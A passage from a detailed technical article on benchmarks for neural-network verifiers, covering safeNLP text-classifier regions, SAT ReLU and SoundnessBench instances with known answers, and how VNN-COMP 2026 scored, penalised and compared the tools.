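which the reduction maps exactly to $z^*$. The search doesn't have to reach that vector. Any sentence will do if its embedding lies in the box, the filter misclassifies it, and a person confirms that it belongs to the region's class. A sentence that meets these conditions is a real failure that the developer can read and fix. If the search finds none, the region stays refuted, and whether the filter fails on any real sentence there remains unknown.

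### What to report beside the proof rate

Casadio and colleagues recommend stating how the regions in every language benchmark were built and reporting their volumes, generalisability and embedding error. Because of the problems above, benchmarks should include more exact versions of those figures. The table gives them for the ten invented regions, assuming that the network classifies the other-class sentence in region 9 correctly and that the counterexample in region 10 matches no known sentence.

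| Figure | Value in the example |
|---|---|
| Regions proved, refuted and undecided | 6, 2 and 2 |
| New sentences of the right class inside proved regions | 9 of 50 |
| New sentences of the right class inside any region | 30 of 50 |
| Other-class sentences inside proved regions | 1 of 40 |
| Proved regions that contain an other-class sentence | 1 of 6 |
| All regions that contain an other-class sentence | 3 of 10 |
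| Refutations backed by a misclassified sentence of the right class | 0 of 2 |
| Refutations explained by an other-class sentence | 1 of 2 |
| Refutations with only a vector as evidence | 1 of 2 |

The report should identify who or what wrote the sentences in each count, and give separate results for each generator and for sentences written by people. It should also give the median and range of the side lengths, and the results for cubes of matching volume. Only the cubes require another run of the verifier. Checking whether a sentence lies in a box takes one pass through the encoder and 60 comparisons.

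## Building instances whose correct answer is known

Others can check a counterexample, but a verifier that reports "unsat" (no counterexample exists) usually provides nothing they can check. If the other verifiers time out on that instance, the verdict depends entirely on one verifier's code being correct. This happens mostly on hard instances, which are also the ones that distinguish the leading tools.

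One example is the ViT benchmark in the 2026 competition, which has 200 instances about two small vision transformers. ACT, a verifier from the University of New South Wales, reported all 200 as proved. The next tool, α,β-CROWN, proved 123, and no tool found a counterexample to any of the 200. We can't tell from Ladner and colleagues' results whether ACT has a better method or a bug. The benchmark's builders removed every image for which a strong PGD attack found a counterexample, so all 200 properties may be true. They warn that, for this reason, the benchmark may not reveal unsound verifiers. As a safeguard, ACT compares its bounds with the values the network produces on sample inputs.

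A faulty verifier can also get a perfect result on this benchmark. In 2023, Marabou reported proofs for all of the benchmark's instances, but according to *SoundnessBench*, these results were unsound because of problems with an external solver. ACT is a different program, so these unsound results are not evidence against it.

SobolBox, another 2026 entrant, searches for a network's most extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation. It answers "unsat" if the outputs it finds rule out a violation. Its developer describes these answers as "high-confidence but unsound", yet the competition credited it with 204 correct "unsat" results in the regular track, so the scores don't show whether a tool proved an answer or guessed it correctly.

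Testing a verifier's soundness therefore requires instances whose answers the builder knows in advance.

### Turning a logical formula into a network

Each instance in Edoardo Manino's SAT ReLU benchmark encodes a random logical formula as a network with one hidden layer. The formula is a set of clauses, such as "$x_1$ or not $x_2$ or $x_3$", and is satisfiable if some choice of true and false for the variables makes every clause true. The network has a counterexample exactly when the formula is satisfiable, so the formula's satisfiability determines the correct answer. Manino generated 50 satisfiable and 50 unsatisfiable formulas, with 2 to 100 variables and between one and five clauses per variable.

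For $v$ variables and $c$ clauses, the network has $v$ inputs, $c+2v$ hidden neurons and two outputs. A counterexample must satisfy $y_1 \ge 1$ and $y_2 \le 0$. The published description doesn't give the weights, but the following reconstruction fits these sizes and conditions.

Take the formula "$x_1$ or $x_2$, and not $x_1$ or not $x_2$", which is true when exactly one variable is true. (The real clauses have three terms each.) Let 1 stand for true and 0 for false. Each clause gets a neuron that outputs 1 if the clause fails and 0 if it holds:

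$$h_1 = \text{ReLU}(1 - x_1 - x_2), \qquad h_2 = \text{ReLU}(x_1 + x_2 - 1).$$

The first output is $y_1 = 1 - h_1 - h_2$, which reaches 1 only if neither clause neuron is active.

The verifier may choose any input between 0 and 1, so the network also needs a way to reject values such as 0.5. Two neurons per variable do this:

$$b(x) = \text{ReLU}(x) - 2\,\text{ReLU}(x - \tfrac{1}{2}).$$

The function $b$ rises from 0 at $x=0$ to ½ at the midpoint and falls to 0 at $x=1$. The second output is $y_2 = b(x_1) + b(x_2)$, so $y_2 \le 0$ only when each input is exactly 0 or 1.

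| Input $(x_1, x_2)$ | $h_1$ | $h_2$ | $y_1$ | $y_2$ | Counterexample? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | Yes |
| (1, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
| (½, ½) | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | No, because $y_2 > 0$ |

The correct answer is "sat", and a verifier can show this with the input (1, 0). Adding the clauses "$x_1$ or not $x_2$" and "not $x_1$ or $x_2$" makes the formula unsatisfiable. Each of the four true-or-false inputs then violates one clause, so $y_1$ is 0 for all of them and the correct answer is "unsat".

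Rounding errors are unlikely to change that answer. An input whose values are all very close to 0 or 1 might pass the test on $y_2$ in computer arithmetic, but $y_1$ would still be close to 0 or below, far from the required 1. This matters for the benchmark in *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level* (2025), which includes 48 SAT ReLU networks and is designed for tools that verify networks written as C programs.

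### What the logical instances exposed

In 2026, α,β-CROWN, NeuralSAT, Bright and Vibecheck solved all 100 SAT ReLU instances. The result is especially useful for Vibecheck because its developers created it in two months with an AI coding assistant, mostly Claude Opus 4.8.

SuperSimple received 14 penalties and CORA received one. The competition counts false proofs and missing or invalid counterexamples together as penalties, so a penalty alone doesn't show that a verifier is unsound. For example, Agate received 42, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug spoiled its counterexamples. CORA correctly answered all 50 unsatisfiable formulas and 49 of the satisfiable ones, so its penalty must concern the remaining satisfiable formula.

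SuperSimple received credit for 31 proofs, which suggests a fault. It never splits a region, and in the reconstruction above no verifier can prove an unsatisfiable three-term formula without splitting. Splitting is necessary because setting every input to ½ gives $y_1 = 1$, and the linear bounds on the ReLUs allow $y_2 = 0$ at the same point.

It may have accepted an upper bound of exactly 1 on $y_1$ as if it were below 1. This mistake would give the right answer on unsatisfiable formulas and a false proof on any satisfiable formula that PGD had failed to solve. PGD left 16 of those, enough to account for the 14 penalties. This is a guess, because the real weights may differ and Ladner and colleagues don't give a cause. If it is right, the 31 credited proofs are also unsound, even though their verdicts are correct.

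SAT ReLU tests only a narrow part of a verifier. Its networks have one hidden layer, and most of the difficulty lies in searching through combinations of true and false values. ACT received no penalties on it, but that is little evidence of how well ACT handles transformers, which use other operations.

### Hiding a counterexample by training

SoundnessBench can cover more kinds of network because it plants counterexamples through training. Each planted counterexample has to be hard for PGD to find. Otherwise, a verifier that runs PGD first would find it and stop before attempting a proof.

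The builders start with 20 random inputs per network and draw non-overlapping ε-cubes around them, with ε = 0.2 or 0.5. In ten of the cubes, they choose a random vector near a corner and assign it the wrong class. The other ten have no planted counterexample, so that a developer can't assume every property is false.

Training then combines two aims. The first is to make the network misclassify each planted vector $\hat{x}_i$. With $y_i$ as the right class, $t_i$ as the wrong one and $f_j$ as the score for class $j$, its loss over the $n$ planted vectors is

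$$L_{\text{CEX}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \max\{0,\ f_{y_i}(\hat{x}_i) - f_{t_i}(\hat{x}_i) + \lambda\}, \qquad \lambda = 0.01.$$

(The paper's printed formula uses the right class's score at the original input instead of at the planted vector. This is presumably a slip, since it doesn't match the paper's definition of a counterexample.) If the right class scores 1.30 at the planted vector and the wrong one 1.20, the loss is 0.11. The loss falls to zero once the wrong class leads by 0.01, so training stops increasing the lead while it is still small. A larger lead would make the counterexample easier for an attack to find.

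The second aim is to classify everything else in the cubes correctly. The builders run PGD in each cube during every pass through the data, and keep the changes it found in the last 300 passes in a set $W_i$. With CE as the usual classification loss (cross-entropy) and $x_i$ as the original inputs,

$$L_{\text{adv}} = \frac{1}{2n}\sum_{i=1}^{2n} \frac{1}{|W_i|}\sum_{\delta \in W_i} \text{CE}(f(x_i+\delta),\, y_i).$$

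The network minimises $L_{\text{CEX}} + L_{\text{adv}}$. These terms conflict because one creates an error that the other would remove. The long memory is essential, since none of the planted counterexamples stayed hidden when the builders kept only the latest change for each cube. With the capped loss, an average of 5.8 to 10 out of ten counterexamples stayed hidden, compared with at most 1.2 with an ordinary loss.

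After training, the builders attacked each cube again with the AutoAttack package and with PGD, which ran for 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points. Of the 260 counterexamples planted in 26 networks, they kept the 206 that both attacks missed. In two networks they examined more closely, the average distance from a planted vector to the nearest correctly classified vector was less than 0.001.

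### The faults it found

*SoundnessBench* reports false proofs by three established verifiers. Two of them, α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, compute bounds with the library auto_LiRPA, which had a fault in its handling of average pooling. This operation slides a window across a grid and averages the numbers inside it. The library computed bounds as if the window always moved by its own width. When the window moved by a different amount, the bounds were incorrect and the library gave no warning. Its developers fixed the fault after receiving the test cases.

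This makes the usual practice of checking verifiers against each other less reliable, because two tools that use the same library can agree on a false proof.

The third verifier, the 2023 version of Marabou, claimed proofs for 19 of 20 planted instances on vision transformers and for all ten on one network that uses the smooth function tanh in place of ReLU. Its developers suspect that the connection to an external solver is at fault, but the exact cause is unknown.

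Marabou also reported proofs for every transformer instance without a planted counterexample, while the other verifiers that supported the networks proved none of them. On a benchmark without known answers, Marabou would have looked far better than the others.

An unsound verifier can still pass SoundnessBench, because the benchmark can expose a fault only if the verifier gets far enough to report "unsat". SoundnessBench deliberately broke α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT by shrinking the input region and the bounds inside the network. The planted counterexamples lie in the outer 2% of the cube's half-width, so a shrinkage of just over 2% removes them from the region. But neither tool reported a false proof until the shrinkage reached between 26% and 50%, depending on the network, presumably because with less shrinkage they still failed to finish a proof.

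### SoundnessBench in the competition

The competition uses a different set of SoundnessBench instances, which in 2026 consists of 60 instances on two networks. Every instance in the 2025 set had a counterexample, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*. A developer who knew this could avoid false proofs by never answering "unsat". According to the 2026 description, only some instances now have planted counterexamples.

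| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Penalties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 14 | 39 | 0 |
| α,β-CROWN | 14 | 45 | 1 |
| PyRAT | 14 | 7 | 0 |
| n2v | 0 | 14 | 0 |
| CORA | 14 | 0 | 0 |
| SuperSimple | 11 | 0 | 0 |
| NeuralSAT | 14 | 13 | 8 |

Five tools proved 14 instances each. If these are the same 14, the properties are probably true, because the five tools don't all rely on the same library for their bounds. NeuralSAT's eight penalties are a reason to examine it, but the total doesn't show how many were for false proofs. α,β-CROWN also drew a penalty, even though its team proposed the benchmark and so knew more than its rivals about how the counterexamples were hidden.

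Ladner and colleagues suggest using known answers as ground truth in future competitions, so the 2026 scores may not have penalised every false proof on a planted instance.

### Planting a counterexample at a real sentence

SAT ReLU uses logical formulas and SoundnessBench uses random numbers, so neither involves text. The adaptations below are untested proposals.

A builder could adapt SoundnessBench by starting from the box around "Are you a robot?" and its 16 variants, which contains the embedding of "Are you a robt?" by construction. The builder would train the classifier to misclassify that embedding by a small margin, while running PGD in the rest of the box to keep the other vectors correctly classified. The correct verdict would be "sat", and the counterexample would be the embedding of a readable sentence.

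The main obstacle is network size. A SoundnessBench network with ten inputs and four large hidden layers has about 2.1 million parameters, roughly 500 times as many as the safeNLP classifier, and contains at most ten hidden counterexamples. The safeNLP classifier is probably too small to contain many hidden counterexamples and still recognise ordinary questions. A benchmark builder would need a larger network and could perhaps use only ten boxes per network.

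Boxes around similar questions can also overlap, unlike the cubes in SoundnessBench. A vector planted in one box may therefore make the property false in others, so the builder has to check every box before recording the answers. The choice of sentence should stay secret, since developers could otherwise find the counterexample by running the published variants through the network.

These instances would test verifiers, not filters. The builder trains the classifier to make mistakes, so its proof rate shouldn't be treated as evidence about chatbot safety.

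### Using word choices as switches

Planting counterexamples produces only false properties, but testing a verifier also requires hard problems whose correct answer is "unsat", meaning that the property holds. Small edit sets can supply both kinds, because a computer can run the model on every permitted sentence and determine the exact answer.

The simplest method would be to list each sentence's embedding in the property file as a separate point. A verifier could solve such an instance by evaluating the network at each point, so the instance would test little more than file reading and arithmetic.

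Borrowing the switches from SAT ReLU would make the problem harder. Suppose each of 16 positions in a text allows two words, with vectors $\phi(w_i)$ and $\phi(w_i')$. The network would take one number $x_i$ between 0 and 1 per position and compute

$$(1-x_i)\,\phi(w_i) + x_i\,\phi(w_i').$$

A value of 0 gives the original word and 1 gives the replacement. The extra output $y_2$ would rule out everything in between, such as the vector halfway between "robot" and "machine". The remaining inputs correspond to $2^{16} = 65{,}536$ sentences, which a computer can quickly run through a small classifier. If the classifier labels them all correctly, the correct verdict is "unsat". Otherwise it is "sat", and every counterexample is a sentence.

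This construction, unlike a box in embedding space, gives the verifier the same finite question that was already answered by enumeration. The verifier has to answer it using bounds and splitting. The builder should drop any instance in which a sentence's score is so close to the boundary that rounding could change the sentence's class.

This works for classifiers that take word vectors directly as input, like the convolutional networks of Jia and colleagues. For safeNLP, the file would have to include the sentence encoder, which is too large for most of these verifiers. ReluSplitter is a partial alternative. A builder could take safeNLP boxes that several unrelated verifiers prove easily, and use ReluSplitter to make the network harder to analyse without changing its outputs. The verdicts would be as reliable as the original proofs.

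### Proofs that another program can check

With known answers, we can test a verifier on a sample of problems. If the verifier produces proofs, a separate and much simpler program can check the evidence for every verdict.

In the small network from the beginning, the output is $x+2y$, with $x \le 6$ and $y \le 5$, and the property is that the output never exceeds 20. As evidence, the verifier could supply the multipliers 1 and 2. Multiplying the first inequality by 1 and the second by 2, then adding them, gives $x+2y \le 16$, which proves the property. The checker only has to multiply and add, and it can use exact fractions to avoid rounding errors. If the verifier has split a neuron, the checker also confirms that the cases cover every possibility and that each has its own valid evidence. A hard instance may need thousands of these cases.

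Checkable proofs would remove the need to trust a verifier when it is the only one claiming a result. They would also work on safeNLP's existing boxes, without planted errors or special networks. But *SoundnessBench* points out that each proof-producing method is specific to a particular verifier and can't test the many tools that produce no proofs.

Ladner and colleagues say that requiring proofs for "unsat" answers is a long-term goal, and they cite three papers on generating such proofs, including one by NeuralSAT's developers. Proof checking would be harder for the ViT benchmark than for safeNLP. Transformers use functions such as softmax, which can't be split into a finite number of linear cases, so the checker would also have to confirm the bounds on those functions.

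## Running verifiers on the same instances and comparing them

A proof rate depends on the verifier as well as the network. In the ANTONIO experiments, Casadio and colleagues trained an R-U-A-Robot classifier with PGD on word regions, then ran two verifiers on that classifier and the same regions. Marabou proved the classifier robust on 45.12% of the regions and ERAN on 10.75%, so running only ERAN would have understated its robustness.

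The gap between the two verifiers also varies too much for a reader to correct for it. In each row below, both verifiers ran on the same network and the same regions.

| Regions | Training | Proved by ERAN | Proved by Marabou |
|---|---|---|---|
| R-U-A-Robot, word | Ordinary | 1.8% | 11.7% |
| R-U-A-Robot, word | PGD in word regions | 10.8% | 45.1% |
| Medical, cubes with ε = 0.05 | Ordinary | 5.0% | 38.0% |
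| Medical, Polyjuice | Ordinary | 50.1% | 61.6% |
| Medical, Polyjuice | PGD in ε-cubes | 59.8% | 66.2% |
| Medical, Polyjuice | PGD in Polyjuice regions | 57.4% | 82.2% |

ERAN found 90% as many proofs as Marabou in the fifth row, but only 13% as many on the medical cubes.

Much of the difference comes from completeness. Suppose the right class leads by at least 0.2 everywhere in a region, but an incomplete verifier's loose bounds guarantee only a lead of −0.1. That verifier has to leave the region undecided. A complete verifier can then split the problem at a ReLU, and if the bounds for the two halves are 0.05 and 0.12, it has a proof. Since both verifiers are sound, Marabou could in principle prove every region that ERAN proves, given enough time.

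Verifiers' settings also affect their results, which makes outside comparisons hard to interpret. In their longer paper, Casadio and colleagues also tried α,β-CROWN and CORA, and Marabou again did better. Yet in the 2026 competition, α,β-CROWN answered correctly on every instance of safeNLP, a benchmark that Casadio and three colleagues built with the same method.

Both results can be right. In the competition, the organisers ran a newer version of α,β-CROWN on a machine with a graphics processor (GPU), using settings its developers chose. One of those settings could matter a lot here. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN can turn a small network into a mixed-integer program, in which each bent ReLU becomes a yes-or-no choice for an exact solver. For some benchmarks it needs a licence for the commercial solver Gurobi. A user who left this option off, or had no licence, might get far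 fewer proofs. Marabou entered neither the 2025 nor the 2026 competition, so the competition results can't show which of the two verifiers is better on these networks.

### safeNLP and its 2026 results

safeNLP joined the competition in 2024. It uses two classifiers with 30 inputs and 128 ReLU neurons each, one for R-U-A-Robot and one for the medical data. The builders trained both with PGD inside semantic regions. For each instance, the verifier has to show that a classifier returns "positive" throughout the box around one sentence's variants.

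The builders picked 1,080 boxes at random and allowed 20 seconds for each. The total is six hours, the competition's limit for each benchmark.

Ladner and colleagues report these results for 2026:

| Verifier | Proved | Refuted | Penalties | Points | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vibecheck | 418 | 662 | 0 | 10,800 | 100 |
| α,β-CROWN | 418 | 662 | 0 | 10,800 | 100 |
| PyRAT | 387 | 660 | 0 | 10,470 | 96.9 |
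| Bright | 278 | 659 | 0 | 9,370 | 86.8 |
| NNV | 254 | 645 | 0 | 8,990 | 83.2 |
| CORA | 258 | 639 | 0 | 8,970 | 83.1 |
| SuperSimple | 161 | 662 | 0 | 8,230 | 76.2 |
| n2v | 161 | 644 | 0 | 8,050 | 74.5 |
| ACT | 139 | 585 | 0 | 7,240 | 67.0 |
| SobolBox | 0 | 203 | 0 | 2,030 | 18.8 |
| nnenum | 262 | 579 | 54 | 310 | 2.9 |
| NeuralSAT | 390 | 573 | 86 | −3,270 | 0 |
| Agate | 162 | 0 | 661 | −97,530 | 0 |

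The classifiers fail somewhere in 61% of the boxes. SuperSimple, the deliberately minimal entrant, found all 662 counterexamples with plain PGD. In the published run times, which cover about the first 190 instances, it usually found one in less than 0.2 seconds, faster than either winner. The refutable instances therefore mostly test whether a verifier can find an easy counterexample and write it down correctly.

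The 418 true properties are more informative about the verifiers. SuperSimple proved 161 of them from bounds alone. It gets those bounds from the library that α,β-CROWN also uses, so the other 257 proofs roughly measure what α,β-CROWN gains by searching further. This is a cleaner comparison than Marabou against ERAN, although SuperSimple and α,β-CROWN ran on different machines.

A complete verifier is sure to reach an answer eventually, but under a limit as short as 20 seconds, the speed of its search matters more. nnenum's developers describe their method for ReLU networks as complete, and NNV can fall back on an exact analysis, yet nnenum proved only 262 of the 418 true properties and NNV only 254.

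The published totals also combine the two safeNLP classifiers, so a verifier could do well on one and badly on the other without the totals showing it. In the experiments by Casadio and colleagues, Marabou proved a much smaller share of the joint regions for R-U-A-Robot than for the medical data. Ladner and colleagues list only one network and 1,054 property files for safeNLP in their summary statistics, although the benchmark's description mentions two networks. Perhaps the two datasets share some file names and a script counted each name once.

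### When the leaders solve everything

Vibecheck and α,β-CROWN settled every safeNLP instance, so the benchmark no longer separates them. Neither tool came close to the time limit, and Vibecheck took at most 10.8 seconds on any of the first 190 or so instances. The two tools also settled every instance in nine of the other 23 benchmarks in the competition's regular track.

safeNLP still separates the rest of the field. SuperSimple's developer suggests treating a benchmark as largely solved once that tool can settle almost all of it, and on safeNLP it settles 76%. The benchmark could also rank the leaders by speed, but the competition has awarded no bonus for speed since 2025. Builders who want to separate the leaders by the number of instances settled will need harder instances, for instance with more hidden neurons.

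A solved benchmark is still useful for finding bugs. Anyone can check the 662 counterexamples by running the network, and at least two separately developed verifiers agree on each of the 418 proofs. If a new version of a verifier contradicts one of these answers, its developers should suspect the new version first. safeNLP has become a text benchmark with known answers, although nobody designed it as one. Its counterexamples are easy to find, so it tests soundness less severely than SoundnessBench does.

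### How one wrong answer cancels fifteen right ones

A correct answer earns 10 points, whether it is a proof or a counterexample. An undecided instance earns nothing and an incorrect answer costs 150 points. With $r$ right answers and $w$ wrong ones, a verifier gets

$$10r - 150w.$$

nnenum settled 841 safeNLP instances correctly, for 8,410 points, and lost 8,100 of them to 54 penalties. SobolBox settled only 203 instances but had no penalties, so it finished with 2,030 points to nnenum's 310. NeuralSAT's 963 correct answers earned 9,630 points, and its 86 penalties cost 12,900.

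The rule discourages guessing. If a verifier's answer is right with probability $p$, reporting it raises the expected score only when $10p > 150(1-p)$, or $p > 93.75\%$. The penalty is reasonable for a false proof, because somebody may deploy a filter relying on it. It is harsh for a badly written counterexample, which loses just as many points although anyone can detect it by running the network once.

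The overall ranking counts a negative total as zero, so Agate's −97,530 counted the same as NeuralSAT's −3,270. NeuralSAT's first 65 penalties cancelled all its points, and the other 21 had no further effect on its ranking.

Those penalties still changed the final ranking. NeuralSAT finished fourth in the regular track with 1,725.5 points, behind PyRAT with 1,813.6. If the organisers had treated NeuralSAT's 86 penalised safeNLP answers as undecided, it would have scored 89.2 on that benchmark and about 1,814.7 overall, just enough for third place.

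A mistake also lowers a tool's score more on a smaller benchmark. On safeNLP, where the best tools earned 10,800 points, one penalty takes 1.4 points off a score out of 100. Cersyve, a benchmark of safety certificates for control systems, has 12 instances, so a perfect run earns only 120 points. nnenum solved three instances, and its one penalty reduced its score to zero.

### Counterexamples that depend on the machine

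Refutations are easy to check except when the counterexample lies almost on the decision boundary. Suppose the right class leads by 0.000002 at some vector in exact arithmetic. Computers round after every step, and a GPU may add the 128 terms of an output score in a different order from a CPU, so the two could disagree about which class leads.

Organisers ran into this problem while preparing the 2025 report. *Finalizing VNN-COMP'25 report* (Wu, 2025), an announcement to participants, describes inputs that violated a property on one machine but not on another. The organisers therefore computed two sets of results, one checking counterexamples with no tolerance and the other with a small tolerance. Only fifth and sixth place changed, with NNV and nnenum swapping positions, according to *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*.

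A tolerance on the input region can create a worse problem because it changes the property being checked. For example, suppose the input has one coordinate, $x$, which may be at most 0.14, and the right class leads by $1.4001 - 10x$. The smallest lead is 0.0001, so the property is true. But if the checker accepts inputs up to 0.0001 outside the region, $x = 0.1401$ counts as a counterexample, since the lead there is $-0.0009$. One verifier could then prove the property while another refuted it, and both answers would count as correct.

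For 2026 the organisers required every submitted input to lie exactly within the original region. They then ran the network on each input with fixed software versions, on the processor of the team's chosen machine, and sorted the results as follows.

| Submitted input | Output in the reference run | Consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Inside the region | Violates the property exactly | Full points, and a rival's "unsat" counts as wrong |
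| Inside the region | Violates it only with a tolerance of 0.0001 | Full points, but no penalty for a rival's "unsat" |
| Inside the region | Does not violate it even with the tolerance | Penalty |
| Outside the region | Not relevant | Penalty |

Under the rule in the second row, two contradictory answers can still each earn full points. If a vector in the region gives the right class a lead of 0.00004, one team can submit it as a counterexample and earn 10 points, while a rival can earn 10 points for proving the property. Ladner and colleagues call the rule a compromise. It makes the result for a borderline case repeatable, although even their reference run uses rounded arithmetic.

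Proofs get no comparable check, so the organisers will notice a false proof caused by rounding only if another tool submits an exact counterexample. PyRAT's developers claim that it accounts for floating-point rounding, but in the 2026 report they limit this claim to runs on a CPU. For small text classifiers, false proofs of this kind are probably a danger only in regions where the smallest lead is almost zero. A builder can find these regions by having each verifier report the lower bound it proved as well as its verdict.

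### Why NeuralSAT lost so many points

NeuralSAT had 94 penalties in the regular track, of which 86 were on safeNLP and eight on SoundnessBench. Ladner and colleagues don't give a cause, and the penalty counts don't separate false proofs from faulty counterexamples.

The available evidence suggests that the penalties came from rejected counterexamples rather than false proofs, but doesn't prove it. Among the first 190 or so safeNLP instances, all the penalties for NeuralSAT and nnenum fall on instances that other tools refuted. False proofs would also fall on such instances, so this alone fits both explanations. But SuperSimple's plain PGD solved every one of the penalized instances, and a verifier is more likely to claim a false proof where violations are tiny and hard to find than where PGD finds one almost immediately. Agate's late bug is an example of a fault in writing counterexamples,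 and Agate received 661 penalties on a benchmark with 662 refutable instances.

The change in the rules may have played a part. The 2025 and 2026 reports list the same version of NeuralSAT's code, so if the entry is up to date, the counterexample check changed between the two competitions without a change to the verifier. PGD clips its inputs to the allowed region, so it often ends exactly on the edge. The 32-bit value nearest to 0.14 is about 0.1400000006, so a tool that clips to 0.14 in 32-bit arithmetic can submit an input that is outside the region by less than a billionth. A strict check might reject that input, depending on how the checker rounds the bound.

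This is a guess. NeuralSAT kept second place under both sets of results in 2025, which counts slightly against the guess, although a loss on one benchmark might not change a ranking. The organisers have published the raw result files, and NeuralSAT's recorded answers to the 86 instances should settle the question. If most of them are "sat", the verifier probably has a problem with its output. If most are "unsat", nobody should trust its other proofs until the developers find the fault.

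### Tuning to public instances

Competitors see the benchmarks long before they submit their tools. The *VNN-COMP'26 Call for Participation* set deadlines of 8 May for new benchmarks and 30 June for final tool scripts, which left more than seven weeks to adjust settings. Benchmarks from earlier years, such as safeNLP, have been public for much longer.

*The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* reports that participants had to choose their settings before the organisers published the final test sets. This prevents teams from tuning their tools to individual regions, but every random draw for safeNLP comes from the same pool of regions and uses the same two classifiers. Developers can still find out which splitting method suits those classifiers and have their tool select it by benchmark name.

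Teams differ in how much they tune their verifiers. NNV's developers choose an approach for each benchmark. NeuralSAT's developers say their tool runs without any tuning, and Agate's developers changed only the number of cases it processes at once for benchmarks with large networks. An untuned result is closer to what an outsider will get than a tuned one, which shows how well the tool can do with expert help. Both are valid, but a single ranking mixes them. Ladner and colleagues list less tuning among their ideas for future competitions.

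After the teams freeze their scripts, the organisers could retrain both safeNLP text classifiers from new random starting weights and draw boxes around questions that weren't in the public pool. Settings that depended on the old weights would lose their advantage, and training such small networks takes very little computing time.

Teams can also influence the benchmarks, since participants vote on which ones enter the regular track and many propose their own. The α,β-CROWN team proposed or helped to propose seven of the 24 regular benchmarks in 2026. This gave the team early knowledge of the networks, though it isn't evidence of favouritism, because someone has to build the benchmarks and verifier developers know what is hard. safeNLP's builders had no verifier in the 2026 competition, so its results are easier to trust in this respect.

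### Machines of equal cost

Each team chooses a rented machine from a list that the organisers treat as equal in cost. In 2026 the choices were:

| Machine | Processor threads | Memory | GPU |
|---|---|---|---|
| p3.2xlarge | 8 | 61 GB | V100, 16 GB |
| m5.16xlarge | 64 | 256 GB | None |
| g5.8xlarge | 32 | 128 GB | A10G, 24 GB |

Comparing tools on machines of equal cost is fair to methods that need different hardware, since a tool that can't use a GPU can run on a machine without one. But the results then depend on both the verifier and the machine. Ten of the 13 tools ran on the g5, and nnenum, SobolBox and SuperSimple ran on the m5. PyRAT moved from the m5 in 2025 to the g5 in 2026, so any improvement between those years could come partly from the GPU.

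NNV ran on the g5 for safeNLP, which may have been the wrong machine. Its developers say that only one of its methods uses a GPU, and that this method gives only probabilistic guarantees. Its main algorithm spreads work over many processor threads, and the g5 has half as many threads as the m5. NNV failed to prove 164 true properties, and it is hard to say how many of them it would have proved on the m5.

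Comparisons should also correct for start-up time. The organisers measured how long each tool took on trivial networks and adjusted the time limits accordingly. ACT needed 10.9 seconds and nnenum 0.9. Without the correction, ACT would have had about half of safeNLP's 20 seconds left for verification. The same delay would hardly matter on a benchmark with a limit of several minutes per instance.

### What a total score rewards

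Each benchmark is scored out of 100 and the final result is the sum of these scores, so every benchmark has the same weight regardless of its size. safeNLP contains 1,080 of the 3,373 regular instances, so it would have nearly a third of the weight if the competition counted solved instances instead.

The drawback is that an instance can be worth far more on one benchmark than on another. α,β-CROWN finished 65.4 points ahead of Vibecheck in the regular track, and 38.9 of those points came from a traffic-sign benchmark, where α,β-CROWN found 36 counterexamples and Vibecheck found 22. The same 14-instance difference would have been worth 1.3 points on safeNLP.

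Summing scores across benchmarks also favors verifiers that enter more of them. Bright finished seventh with 1,000.5 points from 11 benchmarks, and NNV finished fifth with 1,149.5 points from 19. On Bright's 11 benchmarks, Bright scored about 190 points more than NNV. Bright supports only ReLU networks with fully connected or convolutional layers, which would be a serious limitation for a company with many kinds of network. That limitation doesn't matter to a developer who wants to verify a safeNLP-style filter, for whom Bright's higher score on safeNLP is a better guide than the total.

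Because scores are relative, one verifier's results can change the other verifiers' scores. α,β-CROWN received 61.5 points on the ViT benchmark because ACT reported every instance as proved. Without ACT, α,β-CROWN would have received 100 points for the same results.

Someone choosing several verifiers to run together needs to know which instances each one adds. One measure is the Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing a joint result among contributors. Here it splits the credit for each instance equally among the verifiers that settle it. If three verifiers settle an instance, each gets a third of a point, and if only one does, it gets the whole point. A verifier that settles few instances can therefore score well if it settles ones the others don't. On safeNLP, combining verifiers would not settle any more instances, because either of the two leading verifiers settles all of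 them alone.

### A checklist for a fair comparison

1. Give every verifier identical network and property files, and publish them with each tool's version and full settings.

2. Run each tool twice, once with its default settings and once with settings from its developers. Casadio and colleagues' result for α,β-CROWN would be much easier to interpret beside a run of this kind.

3. Let developers tune on public instances, but compare the tools on networks and regions that nobody outside the organising team has seen. The new regions should come from the same generators, with people checking a sample of the variants.

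4. Use one machine for all the tools if possible. If some need a GPU, also run every tool that can manage without one on an ordinary processor, and measure start-up time separately.

5. Report proved, refuted and undecided instances for each classifier, and divide the errors into false proofs, invalid counterexamples and missing counterexamples. A developer needs to know which of these happened, even if the scoring rule treats them alike.

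6. Check that each counterexample lies exactly inside the region, and record by how much the wrong class leads. Where the lead is tiny, repeat the run in 64-bit arithmetic and on a second machine, and list the case as borderline if the answers differ.

7. Include a simple baseline such as SuperSimple and some instances with known answers, such as those from SAT ReLU. The baseline shows how much of the benchmark is easy, and the known answers may expose false proofs that no rival would catch.

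8. Show how many instances each tool settles within 1, 5, 10 and 20 seconds. Two verifiers that tie at the limit may be far apart at one second, which matters to a developer who has to check thousands of regions after each retraining.

9. Publish the answer and running time for every instance, so that readers can apply their own weights. They should also be able to repeat the runs. The competition's organisers have released their evaluation platform, which runs the same procedure on a local server.

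## Testing models too large for these verifiers

Each safeNLP classifier has about 4,200 parameters. BERT's base version has around 110 million, 26,000 times as many. OpenAI's GPT-3, from 2020, has 175 billion, about 40 million times as many. The companies behind the leading chatbots mostly don't disclose the size of their current models. safeNLP avoids this size problem by verifying only a small classifier on top of a frozen encoder, but a chatbot that writes its own replies may have no such classifier. Researchers have extended proofs to small transformers, the kind of network behind BERT and GPT-3. For larger models they rely on random sampling, which works at any size but gives a different kind of guarantee.

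### Why self-attention is hard to bound

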